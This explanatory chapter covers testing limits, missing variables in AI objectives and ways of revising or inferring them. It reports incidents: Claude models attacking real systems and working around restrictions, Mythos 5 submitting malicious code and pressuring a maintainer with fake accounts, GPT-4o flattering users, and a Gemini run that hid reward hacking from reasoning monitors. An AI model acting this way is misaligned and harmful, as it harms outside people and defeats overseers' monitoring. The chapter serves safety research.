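When no trial has failed, statisticians can use the "rule of three" to put an upper limit on the failure rate. After n trials without a failure, they can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than 3/n. For 300 trials, that limit is 1 per cent. The rule assumes that each trial has the same chance p of failing, independently of the others. The chance that all n trials succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n.

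Designers of life-critical equipment may want no more than one failure per billion hours. To support that figure by testing alone, they would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take 342,000 years with one machine running continuously, or 342 years with a thousand. If one failure occurred, they would need about 4.7 billion hours in all.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers an even stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. On average, a system that just met it would fail once in 10 billion hours, so testers with one copy would wait 1.14 million years to see a failure, and with 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years.

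Butler and Finelli of NASA also examined two possible shortcuts. The first is to fix bugs as they appear, measure how quickly the program improves, and extrapolate. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure rate per input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

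The second shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the answer most of them give. Suppose each version runs once a second and gives a wrong answer once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, two will be wrong together about once in 100 million hours. But if they tend to fail on the same inputs, the system could fail as often as once in 100 hours.

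Experiments suggest that separately written versions of a program tend to fail together. Knight and Leveson ran 27 such versions on a million inputs, and several versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People working separately evidently make some of the same mistakes, which is also a reason to doubt that two hazard analyses are independent searches.

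Testing can't establish independence at these levels of reliability either. Butler and Finelli describe versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. Testers who then assumed independence would conclude the system was about 300 times more reliable than it was.

These results apply to systems that testers can't run much faster than in normal use. If a program handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls from over a million years to about 16 months. A simulator can speed up testing in a similar way, but it contains only the variables its makers put in. A mathematical proof that a program meets its specification avoids billions of hours of testing, but it doesn't cover anything the specification omits.

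### Why the estimates fail for systems that search

Neither the Good–Turing estimate nor the rule of three identifies the missing variable. A designer who learns that 2 per cent of future incidents will be of a new type still doesn't know what to add to the objective. The estimates don't indicate severity either, so the new incidents could involve anything from scratched furniture to deaths.

They also apply only while conditions stay the same. A million uneventful runs by a robot vacuum cleaner would support an estimated failure rate below three in a million, but only in homes like those where it ran. If nobody in those homes slept on the floor, the record would provide no evidence about the danger to people who do.

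A system that searches for high reward can break this assumption even if its surroundings don't change. Suppose that one plan in a million is harmful but gets an exceptionally high score by exploiting an omitted variable. Testers who try 3,000 random plans will almost certainly find nothing wrong, which supports a failure rate of at most one in a thousand. The designer then builds a system that generates 3 million random plans and carries out the highest-scoring one. There is a 95 per cent chance that the 3 million include a harmful plan, and if they do, the system will choose it, even though harmful plans are as rare as before. The narrow spike in the proxy that Cross and colleagues constructed is an extreme case.

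Testers can partly avoid the problem by testing the plans that the system chooses. The rule of three then applies to that system, in those conditions and with that amount of search, but it may not apply to the next version. If the system had considered only 3,000 plans at a time, it would have chosen a harmful one in about 0.3 per cent of runs, and a hundred runs without a failure would have been unsurprising. Pan and colleagues saw a similar change when they trained larger models in their simulated epidemic.

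### Changing beliefs when a new possibility appears

When a designer discovers a new hazard, their other beliefs may need to change too. Bayes' rule, the standard method of updating probabilities, shows how to shift belief among possibilities already on the list, but not how to add one. Decision theorists call the designer's state before the discovery "unawareness", which means lacking the idea of something rather than being unsure whether it is true.

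Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that when someone discovers a new possibility, the old ones should keep their relative probabilities. Suppose a designer thinks a robot has a 90 per cent chance of delivering a box safely and a 10 per cent chance of dropping it. The designer then realises that the robot might instead short out an electrical socket, and gives this a probability of δ. The other two probabilities become 0.9(1 − δ) and 0.1(1 − δ). If δ is 20 per cent, they are 72 and 8 per cent, so safe delivery is still nine times as likely as dropping the box. The name comes from reversing an ordinary Bayesian update. If the designer later rules out the short circuit, Bayes' rule restores the original 90 and 10 per cent.

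The rule doesn't determine δ. Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory "does not predict the probability of the new events". Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, show that if the results of different actions are independent, the probabilities of the newly discovered results are enough to work out all the others. In their example, independence is a reasonable assumption for the risk of groundwater contamination from fracking and the risk of fire from importing liquefied gas. It fails for the risks of catching HIV from shared needles and from unprotected sex, because both depend on how common the virus is. Even when the assumption holds, someone has to supply δ. The Good–Turing estimate can't supply it, because its 2 per cent covers all unseen types together.

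In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson also argue that the old ratios should sometimes change. They imagine someone whose partner claims to be working late. This person sees the partner enter a friend's house and concludes that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party. This new possibility makes an affair less likely relative to an innocent friendship, although both explanations were on the original list.

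Discovering an unlisted variable often changes earlier judgments about which option is riskier. Before anyone thought of ozone, an engineer would reasonably have considered ammonia, which is toxic, much more likely than CFCs to be the more harmful refrigerant. The discovery of ozone damage added a new harm to the list and changed that comparison.

One possible defence of the rule is that the person first becomes aware of the new possibility, keeping the old ratios, and then, in a second step, treats it as evidence. Steele and Stefánsson reply that the second step would be odd, since the person has learned nothing further. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, divides the change differently to answer similar counterexamples by Mahtani. On this view, people first revise their understanding of what is possible and then extend their beliefs to it, and a rule such as Karni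 and Vierø's can apply only to the second step.

Choices can change even more than beliefs. Chambers and Hayashi (2018), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, prove that when a new consequence appears, Karni and Vierø's theory allows any reversal of preference among the available actions. This is realistic, since engineers had to replace CFCs, once the preferred refrigerants, after their damage to the ozone layer was discovered. But it means we can't use the theory to predict which decisions will stay the same after a discovery.

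Some philosophers try to prepare for discoveries by adding "something else" to the list of possibilities, much as Everett and Dezfuli add unknown causes to a risk model. To use it in a decision, a designer must give "something else" a value as well as a probability. A 2 per cent chance of losing 10 points lowers an action's expected score by 0.2, but if the possible loss is 10,000 points, the expected score falls by 200. The designer can't work out the right figure from past events, though a pessimistic agent would assume a bad one. If every action gets the same figures, "something else" doesn't affect the choice. It makes a difference only when the designer has reason to think that some actions are more likely than others to bring a bad surprise, for instance because nobody has tried them.

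## Revising an objective after a failure

When a hazard that nobody listed causes harm, designers usually work out which variable was missing, revise the objective to account for it, retrain or redeploy the system, and watch for the next failure. Inquiries into bridge and aircraft failures changed engineering rules in much the same way, though AI developers can sometimes repeat the process within days.

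The addition can take several forms. The office robot scores 4 points by going through the vase and 2 by going round it. A designer who finds the broken vase can add a penalty for breaking it, which must be more than 2 points to make the robot go round. A constraint against touching the vase has the same effect without requiring the designer to choose a number. The designer can also leave the objective alone and add a test that blocks the release of any robot that breaks a vase in a practice room. For a language model, the designer can write a rule in ordinary words and train the model to follow it.

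The designer must also decide how broadly to define the missing variable, and one failure rarely settles this. The broken object was a vase, but it was also fragile, expensive and somebody else's property. A penalty for breaking vases is easy to define but covers very little, so the designer may prefer to penalize damage to anything its owner values, although such damage is hard to measure.

### What revision can guarantee

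Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extend their model, in which attributes compete for a shared budget, to let the designer revise the proxy. At regular intervals, the designer looks at everything that has happened so far, then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the system off. Each proxy can still contain only a limited number of attributes, so the designer can't keep adding attributes until the proxy is complete.

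Revising the objective does not protect against a sufficiently wasteful system. Such a system might raise a listed attribute by 0.001 while lowering an omitted one by 1,000, and still increase its proxy score. However short the interval between reviews, a system could be wasteful enough to do net harm before the first one. The best the designer can guarantee is therefore no change, by switching the system off at once (Proposition 3).

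Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find this result unsatisfying, so they also consider an efficient system, which does no damage unless it gains something. It lowers an omitted attribute only to free budget for a listed one, and only as much as necessary.

With an efficient system, the designer can improve true utility by choosing the right attributes for the proxy. In Theorem 3, these are the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the most utility per unit of budget. The proxy scores them as the true objective would if the omitted attributes stayed at their present values. Any change the system makes that raises this proxy then also raises true utility, as long as the system stays close enough to the current state.

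The recommender system shows why. Initially, revenue is far more sensitive to its budget than diversity is. If the system moves 0.14 units of budget from diversity to revenue, revenue rises by about 0.07 and diversity falls by about 0.01. The sensitivities change as the budget shifts, but for a small shift these changes matter less than the initial gap between the sensitivities.

Proposition 4 turns this into a procedure in which the designer recalculates the sensitivities and updates the proxy after each interval. If the system changes the world at a speed of at most ε and the designer reviews it every δ units of time, the world can move no further than εδ between reviews. Utility improves in every interval if that distance is short enough for Theorem 3 to apply. In the recommender example, a designer who checks often can stop the system when utility reaches its peak of 20. If the system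 reaches its final state before the first review, utility will already have fallen below its starting value.

Guaranteed improvement can also stop well short of the best result. Suppose the recommender starts with revenue at 1, engagement at 3, diversity at 9 and well-being at 3, for a utility of 16, and the proxy can include only one attribute. Revenue has the highest sensitivity, so the designer chooses it. An efficient system might raise revenue by taking budget only from engagement until both are at about 2.24. Utility is then 16.5, and the two attributes are equally sensitive, so Theorem 3 no longer guarantees an improvement. A utility of 20 was possible, but diversity still uses most of the budget.

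### What the designer must already know

To rank the attributes by sensitivity, the designer has to know all of them, including the ones left out of the proxy, and have a rough idea of each one's current level, how much it matters at that level, and how much budget it uses. The theorem therefore helps with variables that designers know about but leave out because they are difficult to include. It doesn't help with variables that nobody has thought of yet, as was once true of ozone depletion.

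The requirement can be hard to meet even for known variables. In the recommender example, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe community well-being as extremely challenging to measure. But the designer doesn't need an exact figure if they know that well-being currently matters less per unit of budget than the attributes in the proxy, and notice when this stops being true. A survey of a few hundred users might be enough for that, even if it were too slow and noisy to use as a reward.

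Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the system must also not hinder the designer's ability to change its proxy. Their model allows damage to be undone. If diversity falls too low, the designer can include it in the next proxy and the system will raise it again. Assuming that damage is reversible is reasonable for the mix of posts in a feed, but not for an extinct species or a leaked medical record.

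### A missing variable in GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is a post-mortem on an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. Sycophancy usually means flattering people or agreeing with them too readily. After the update, the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The fault in training was therefore closer to weighting the signals wrongly than to leaving one out.

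None of the tests before launch specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The Model Spec, the company's written description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but a written rule has little effect unless the rewards or tests enforce it.

OpenAI had also given the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The trial relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had added to the training, so it was poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to please. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

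The release began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

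Restoring the old model ended the immediate problem but could not undo what users had done on the new model's advice. For later releases, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testers. It also decided that behavioural problems such as deception or unreliability could block a launch even when the usual measures looked good. This last change is the broadest because it lets testers stop a release over a fault that has no test yet.

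OpenAI also noted that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. Sycophancy does more harm in a conversation about whether to stop taking medication than in one about a spreadsheet. Tests that were adequate for the earlier uses could therefore have become inadequate even if the model had not changed.

### When the first diagnosis is wrong

The GPT-4o failure was obvious within days. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents that took longer to find and explain. Anthropic's Claude models were doing security exercises that required them to retrieve hidden information from a practice machine. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In seven runs, models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

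Two omissions contributed to the failure. The exercise instructions did not state which systems the model was allowed to target. Anthropic's pre-release tests had also never included a security exercise that contained signs both that it was simulated and that it was real, and that could not be solved within its permitted bounds. Such an exercise tests whether a model will stop when it can complete the task only by exceeding those bounds.

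In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents after reviewing 141,006 runs. In August it found a fourth, dating from January, while gathering records for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The July review, which relied on an AI agent to search the records, had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including many from training and other kinds of test, and found no other cases as serious.

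Anthropic also changed its diagnosis. In July it thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that their surroundings were simulated. If so, the main fix would be to close the internet connection. Anthropic then reran parts of the records with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the surroundings were real did not meaningfully change the behaviour of one model, Claude Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that this model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and was willing to cause harm to finish its task.

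Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. Clearer instructions might therefore have prevented much of the harm from Opus 4.7, while Mythos 5 probably needed different training. A designer who had seen only the two outcomes would have had little reason to treat the models differently.

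Anthropic added tests for these behaviours, strengthened its monitoring, secured its test environments and set requirements for the outside companies that run tests with unreleased models. It also renewed its efforts to fix or remove training tasks that reward misbehaviour. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

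It is hard to say what caused this large improvement. Anthropic suspects that changes to its training tasks helped, though it found no single root cause for the original behaviour. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30 per cent figure might overstate how often they would attack a real system.

### Repairs that cover one setting

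Anthropic believes that the four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been properly cut off from the internet. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions an incident that this fix would not have prevented. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

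Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, some involving US government websites. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form that it should not have, and got around restrictions on data and on its own web tool. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world effects.

These cases arose from ordinary work such as web searches, data collection and filling in forms, according to a summary on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR (2026). Most fitted a pattern that Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude worked around an obstacle instead of stopping when it could not finish a task as instructed. The missing variable, whether the model had permission to do what the task seemed to require, was much the same as in the security exercises. A repair that applied only to those exercises would not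 have covered these cases.

Anthropic switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could check their security and monitoring. It thought some of the failures might not have occurred if the tasks had specified the target, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. But real users give ambiguous instructions every day, so the company also relies on training and on classifiers, programs that detect unwanted actions. Cutting the connection protects outsiders during tests, but makes the tests less like ordinary use, where Claude often has internet access.

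### How a repair can move a problem

A repair can also cause a new harm by making a different shortcut the most rewarding option. Suppose the office robot has a third route, which takes seven seconds, knocks over a lamp and scores 3. The route through the vase scores 4, and the harmless route scores 2. If the designer adds a 3-point penalty for breaking the vase, the vase route drops to 1 and the robot switches to the lamp route.

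The new harm often resembles the old one because both score well for the same reason. Here, each shortcut saves time.

This displacement needn't go on forever. Once the designer has penalised the lamp route too, the robot's best remaining option is harmless. More generally, patching works once no unpenalised harmful plan scores higher than the best harmless one. If each patch covers only one plan, the designer may need to see a failure for every harmful plan that initially scores higher, whether there are two or thousands. A broader repair, such as a penalty for damaging any furniture, could prevent many of these failures at once.

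A repair that targets a sign of harmful behaviour can also change that sign and leave the behaviour in place. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking, which means earning the reward without properly doing the task, accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and was not part of any model that Google released.

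During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, so anyone who judged the repair by those words would have seen a large improvement while the problem was getting worse. Features associated with shortcuts became 26 per cent more frequent in the model's solutions, and the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80, and the number it did not mention would have risen from 11 to 46.

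In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but weaker evidence that it caused the increase in shortcuts, since training on an imperfect reward can increase them even without the penalty.

A model's written reasoning can mislead a monitor even when nobody has mistakenly penalised that reasoning. Anthropic tested new monitors that look for sabotage and recklessness in a model's reasoning, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Because the model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, the monitors concluded that nobody was being harmed. Other safeguards, which can block an action as it happens, would have caught the incident.

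Designers can check for displacement using measures that they keep out of training. Google could tell that shortcuts had increased because it examined the solutions as well as the reasoning. A measure can detect displacement only if it covers the new behaviour, so counting broken lamps would not show that the robot had started denting the walls.

### How far revision can be relied on

The main argument for revision is that it has usually worked. Marklund and colleagues observe that most published examples of reward hacking are benign and that designers can typically fix them by modifying the objective. Revision also doesn't require a complete specification in advance, which could take an enormous amount of information. The designer only has to deal with the failures that occur, and each one provides details that would have been hard to imagine beforehand.

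There is some evidence that repeated revision makes models better behaved in general. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is consistent with developers having learned from earlier failures, though Google's experience is a reason to check that the cheating has not just become harder to see.

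The record of past failures comes mostly from systems that could not have done much damage. In the model that Marklund and colleagues use, a system that acts at random is safe, because causing a catastrophe takes skill. Past failures may therefore have been recoverable partly because the systems were weak, so those recoveries give little assurance about stronger systems. The record also leaves out failures nobody has noticed.

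Revision is riskiest when a failure might be irreversible. Suppose designers need 20 failures to find all the important missing variables, and each failure independently has a 1 per cent chance of causing permanent, large-scale harm. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 18 per cent. If narrow repairs mean they need 200 failures, the chance rises to about 87 per cent. These figures are illustrative, but they show why the breadth of each repair matters even when most failures are harmless.

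Slow detection adds to the harm. OpenAI noticed the GPT-4o problem about three days after the release began, while Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident. A system that caused harm at a steady rate would do around 70 times as much in seven months as in three days. Harm also depends on scale, and the GPT-4o update reached a vast number of people, whereas the security incidents involved only seven runs. Designers therefore need to notice problems fastest in the most widely used systems. They can't rely on users to report every fault, since many users liked the sycophantic model.

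Experiments can partly answer whether a repair works beyond the failure that prompted it. Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test kept separate from that training, so the benefit extended beyond the examples the model had practised on. The company's pre-release tests now cover the four security incidents, but it expects there are other gaps it has not found.

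## Finding missing variables before a failure

Designers often don't have to wait for a failure to discover a missing variable, because people already care about it and their concern leaves evidence. This evidence appears in how people keep their homes, how they react when a robot starts to go wrong, how they answer questions, and what they write. Researchers have tried to use all four sources.

### Reading preferences from the state of the world

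A household robot starts work in rooms where people already live. If an unbroken vase stands in the middle of the floor, people have presumably been walking round it. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turn this observation into an algorithm. In their example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. The robot then reasons in four steps:

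1. It considers different reward functions that Alice might have, some of which penalise broken vases.
2. For each one, it simulates how she would have moved around before it arrived. The simulated Alice nearly always takes an action that is much better than the others, but chooses almost at random when the difference is small.
3. It adds up the probabilities of all the histories that end with the room as it now looks.
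4. It adopts the reward function that makes this room most likely, and adds it to the reward Alice specified.

Suppose someone who doesn't care about the vase has a 1 in 2 chance of breaking it each time they cross the room, and someone who does care has a 1 in 100 chance. The vase has a 3 per cent chance of surviving five crossings if the person doesn't care and a 95 per cent chance if they do. If the vase is still intact after five crossings, a robot that started with no view either way should be about 97 per cent confident that the person cares. After one crossing, it would be only 66 per cent confident.

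The inference works only if carelessness would have left a trace. In Alice's room, walking on the carpet leaves no mark, so the room would look the same whether or not she cared about the carpet. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes the opposite case, in which a carpet is so pristine that people must have avoided walking on it, and a robot can reasonably infer that it should avoid it too.

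Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in gridworlds, small simulated rooms divided into squares. They compared it with following the specified reward alone and with two simple impact penalties, one for any change to the room's features and one for making other states harder to reach.

| Test | Specified reward alone | Penalty for any change | Penalty for lost states | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
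| Vase on the route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train on the route | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to pick, but no stated task | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train that needs a battery, which the reward ignores | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

With the penalty for any change, the robot immediately broke the toy train, because a broken train stays in one place. In the battery test, one of the two batteries was gone and the train was running. The robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to keep going, so it put the last battery in the train, which both penalties discouraged as a side effect.

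The algorithm failed to protect the distant vase because none of Alice's sensible routes went near it. The vase would have survived whether or not she cared about it, so the robot gave it almost no weight and walked through it. When the researchers withheld Alice's starting point, the robot avoided the vase because it considered histories in which she had started at the purple door and would have broken the vase by taking the shortest path. The robot did better with less information only because it inferred that Alice might have taken care to avoid the vase, when in fact it had never been in her way.

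The robot must also assume how long Alice has been living there, and it learns little if it assumes too short a time. If it assumes too long a time, it still learns what to avoid but can misjudge what she wants done. For example, picking only two apples in 100 steps would suggest that she doesn't want apples much. Shah and colleagues doubt that a robot should infer tasks at all, because it might carry out an inferred task instead of the one Alice set.

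Shah and colleagues had already included the number of broken vases in the robot's description of the room, so the algorithm inferred that variable's weight but did not discover the variable. They also gave the robot an exact model of how its world worked. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced the hand-written description and the exact model with learned ones, and reproduced a skill in a physics simulator from a single state. That state came from a system performing the skill perfectly, whereas a real home reflects years of compromise between several people.

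Another assumption is that people made the world the way they like it. Shah and colleagues point out that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, but the oxygen is there in spite of what they do, so the algorithm would not infer that they want it.

### Learning a new feature from a correction

People often step in before a robot does damage. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2020) describes a robot arm that carries a cup over a laptop until someone pushes the arm aside. Robots that learn from such corrections usually adjust the weights on features they already have, such as the cup's angle and its height above the table. If none of these features involves the laptop, the robot may learn the wrong lesson from the push.

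Bobu and colleagues therefore have the robot test whether its features can explain the push. It assumes that the probability that a person chooses a path is proportional to eᵝᴿ, where R is the path's reward and β measures how well that reward predicts what people do. Suppose there are only two paths, and that even with the best-fitting weights, the person's path scores 2 points less than the robot's. The person had a 12 per cent chance of choosing that path if β is 1, and a 50 per cent chance if β is 0, which means that people choose at random. The push is evidence for a low β. If the person's path had scored 2 points more, a β of 1 would have given it a probability of 88 per cent, and the robot would only have adjusted its weights. When the estimate of β falls below a set threshold, the robot concludes that it lacks a feature.

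A clumsy push can also produce a low β, so the robot will sometimes look for a feature that doesn't exist. Raising the threshold makes this more common, but lowering it makes the robot more likely to misread a real concern.

Once the robot has detected a gap, it asks the person for "feature traces". The person places the arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable, then repeats this in other directions. The robot assumes that the missing feature starts close to 1, falls along each trace and ends close to 0, so it treats the earlier of any two positions on a trace as having more of the feature. A trace of 39 positions, the average length in the experiments, provides 741 comparisons. A neural network learns a function that fits these comparisons. The robot then adds the function to its reward and uses the original push to set the function's weight.

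A real robot arm learned good approximations of most of the six features tested, using ten traces for each. The least accurate was one that discouraged passing between two objects. In three tasks that each had one feature missing, the method recovered the true reward more accurately than a standard method that learns from complete demonstrations, regardless of the amount of data. Twelve volunteers with technical backgrounds then taught features in a simulator. Their features were much closer in accuracy to the experts' than to random ones, and the resulting rewards were still better than those learned from demonstrations that experts gave on the real arm.

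These experiments mainly tested the teaching. The detection test came from earlier work, and the researchers had told the volunteers what to teach. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to test features that people know only implicitly, and that people might not know how to teach something as abstract as comfort.

Pushing a robot's arm to correct it is also ambiguous, because the push changes the arm's distance from everything in the room. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) proposes that the person move an object instead while the robot's motion stays the same, so that only that object can explain the correction.

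Feature traces work in more cases than Shah and colleagues' algorithm because nobody has to define the missing feature in advance. But the robot can learn a feature only from what it senses. Bobu's robot could learn to avoid the laptop because its input included the laptop's position. Its input didn't include temperature, so it could not have learned to avoid spills only when the coffee was hot.

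The person must also notice the problem in time. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method so people can teach each feature before the robot learns the task. People no longer have to wait for a mistake, but they must think of the laptop without seeing a cup pass over it.

### Choosing what to ask

A robot can also ask before it acts, but people will not answer questions about every object in a house. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, studies how to choose a few good questions. Their robot divides features into those it may change, those it must not change and those it is unsure about. It leaves the uncertain ones alone until it gets permission.

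In the paper's example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The fastest route would dirty a carpet. Other routes require the robot to open a door and either move one of two boxes or walk around them. The room also contains a third box and another door, but no route worth taking would change either of these, so the algorithm generates no questions about them.

The robot chooses among the remaining questions by minimax regret, which means making the largest possible missed gain as small as possible. Suppose it knows a slow, safe route worth 0 points. Crossing the carpet would be worth 10, opening the door and walking round the boxes would be worth 4, and the robot can ask about only one object. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is off limits and the door would have been fine, so it misses 4 points. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that the door is off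 limits and the carpet would have been fine, so it misses 10. It therefore asks about the carpet, and it can make this choice without knowing how likely either answer is.

When the robot knows no safe route, the method in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) uses probabilities to keep the expected number of questions low. In one example, the upper route changes features A and B, and the lower route changes A and C. The chance that the human permits a change is 50 per cent for A and 60 per cent each for B and C. Asking about A first takes 1.7 questions on average, compared with 2.24 for starting with B or C, because a refusal on A rules out both routes.

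The same layout shows why the robot can ask only about what it represents. Let A be a carpet, B a door and C a box, and suppose that opening the door lets the cat escape. The robot's description of the house includes these three objects but not the cat, so the robot can't distinguish a house with the cat inside from one with the cat outside, and it can't ask whether the cat may leave. It can ask whether to open the door. An owner who remembers the cat will refuse, so the question may still protect the cat, but an owner who is thinking only of draughts will agree.

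Suppose that moving the box wakes a baby. If the owner has already said that the robot may dirty the carpet and move the box, the robot has nothing left to ask. Its cautious rule protects uncertain features only if they are on its list, so it can disturb anything else without noticing. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that someone gives the robot its features and that the human understands them.

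*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that says in ordinary language which feature it is unsure about, such as a person or a laptop, and then asks for demonstrations. This may help people choose useful demonstrations, but the robot can name only features it already represents.

### Filling gaps with general knowledge

A language model can use everyday facts to fill gaps in an objective, much as courts use law and custom to fill gaps in a contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield drew this comparison with their example of the mover and the vase. *Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2023) develops the legal side of the idea. Legislators, like the parties to a contract, can't predict every case, so lawyers rely on standards, such as "drive with reasonable care", as well as precise rules, such as "drive below 30 miles per hour". A standard can cover a situation its author never imagined, because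 people share an understanding of what it means. Nay proposes that AI systems learn this kind of interpretation from legal texts and processes.

A written principle for a language model, such as "avoid damage that the owner would object to", can work like a standard. Designers can also ask a model to list what a plan might damage, then check the list and add the important items to the objective. Unlike Zhang's robot, the model can list a cat even if nobody included one in its description of the house.

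Legal knowledge also has gaps. Nay accepts that law partly reflects who has held political power and doesn't perfectly combine what citizens want. The law also contains nothing about one owner's attachment to a chipped mug. Enforcement is a more serious weakness in the comparison. The mover has to pay for a broken vase, so the implied terms affect what she does as well as what she knows. A model may correctly predict what the owner would object to and still do it.

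The office agents in *Task Success Is Not Enough* made fewer unauthorised changes when requests were unambiguous, which suggests that many of the violations came from failing to ask what the user meant. But a test like this, which counts unwanted changes, can't show whether an agent failed to foresee that the user might object or foresaw it and went ahead anyway.

### When a model recognises a harm and acts anyway

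The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) separated the two questions when it investigated unauthorised online actions by Claude Mythos 5 during an AISI test. In the July 2026 test, the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with its usual cybersecurity safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

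*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on AISI's investigation, describes how the researchers returned to the point just before the model submitted the code. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of its work so far. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue, with simulated responses to its actions, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

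The extra information changed the model's answers but not its behaviour. After an average of about four additions, it was more likely than not to answer that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run.

Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 pieces of information reduced the attacks to three in 25 runs. The explicit prohibition usually worked where facts that implied the same conclusion had failed. Järviniemi and colleagues still found the three attacks concerning. The failure without the prohibition is probably worse news for designers who hope that a model will work out unstated limits, because they can explicitly prohibit only harms they have thought of.

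Six of the seven models in this experiment, including two from OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack, possibly in part because it suspected an alignment test.

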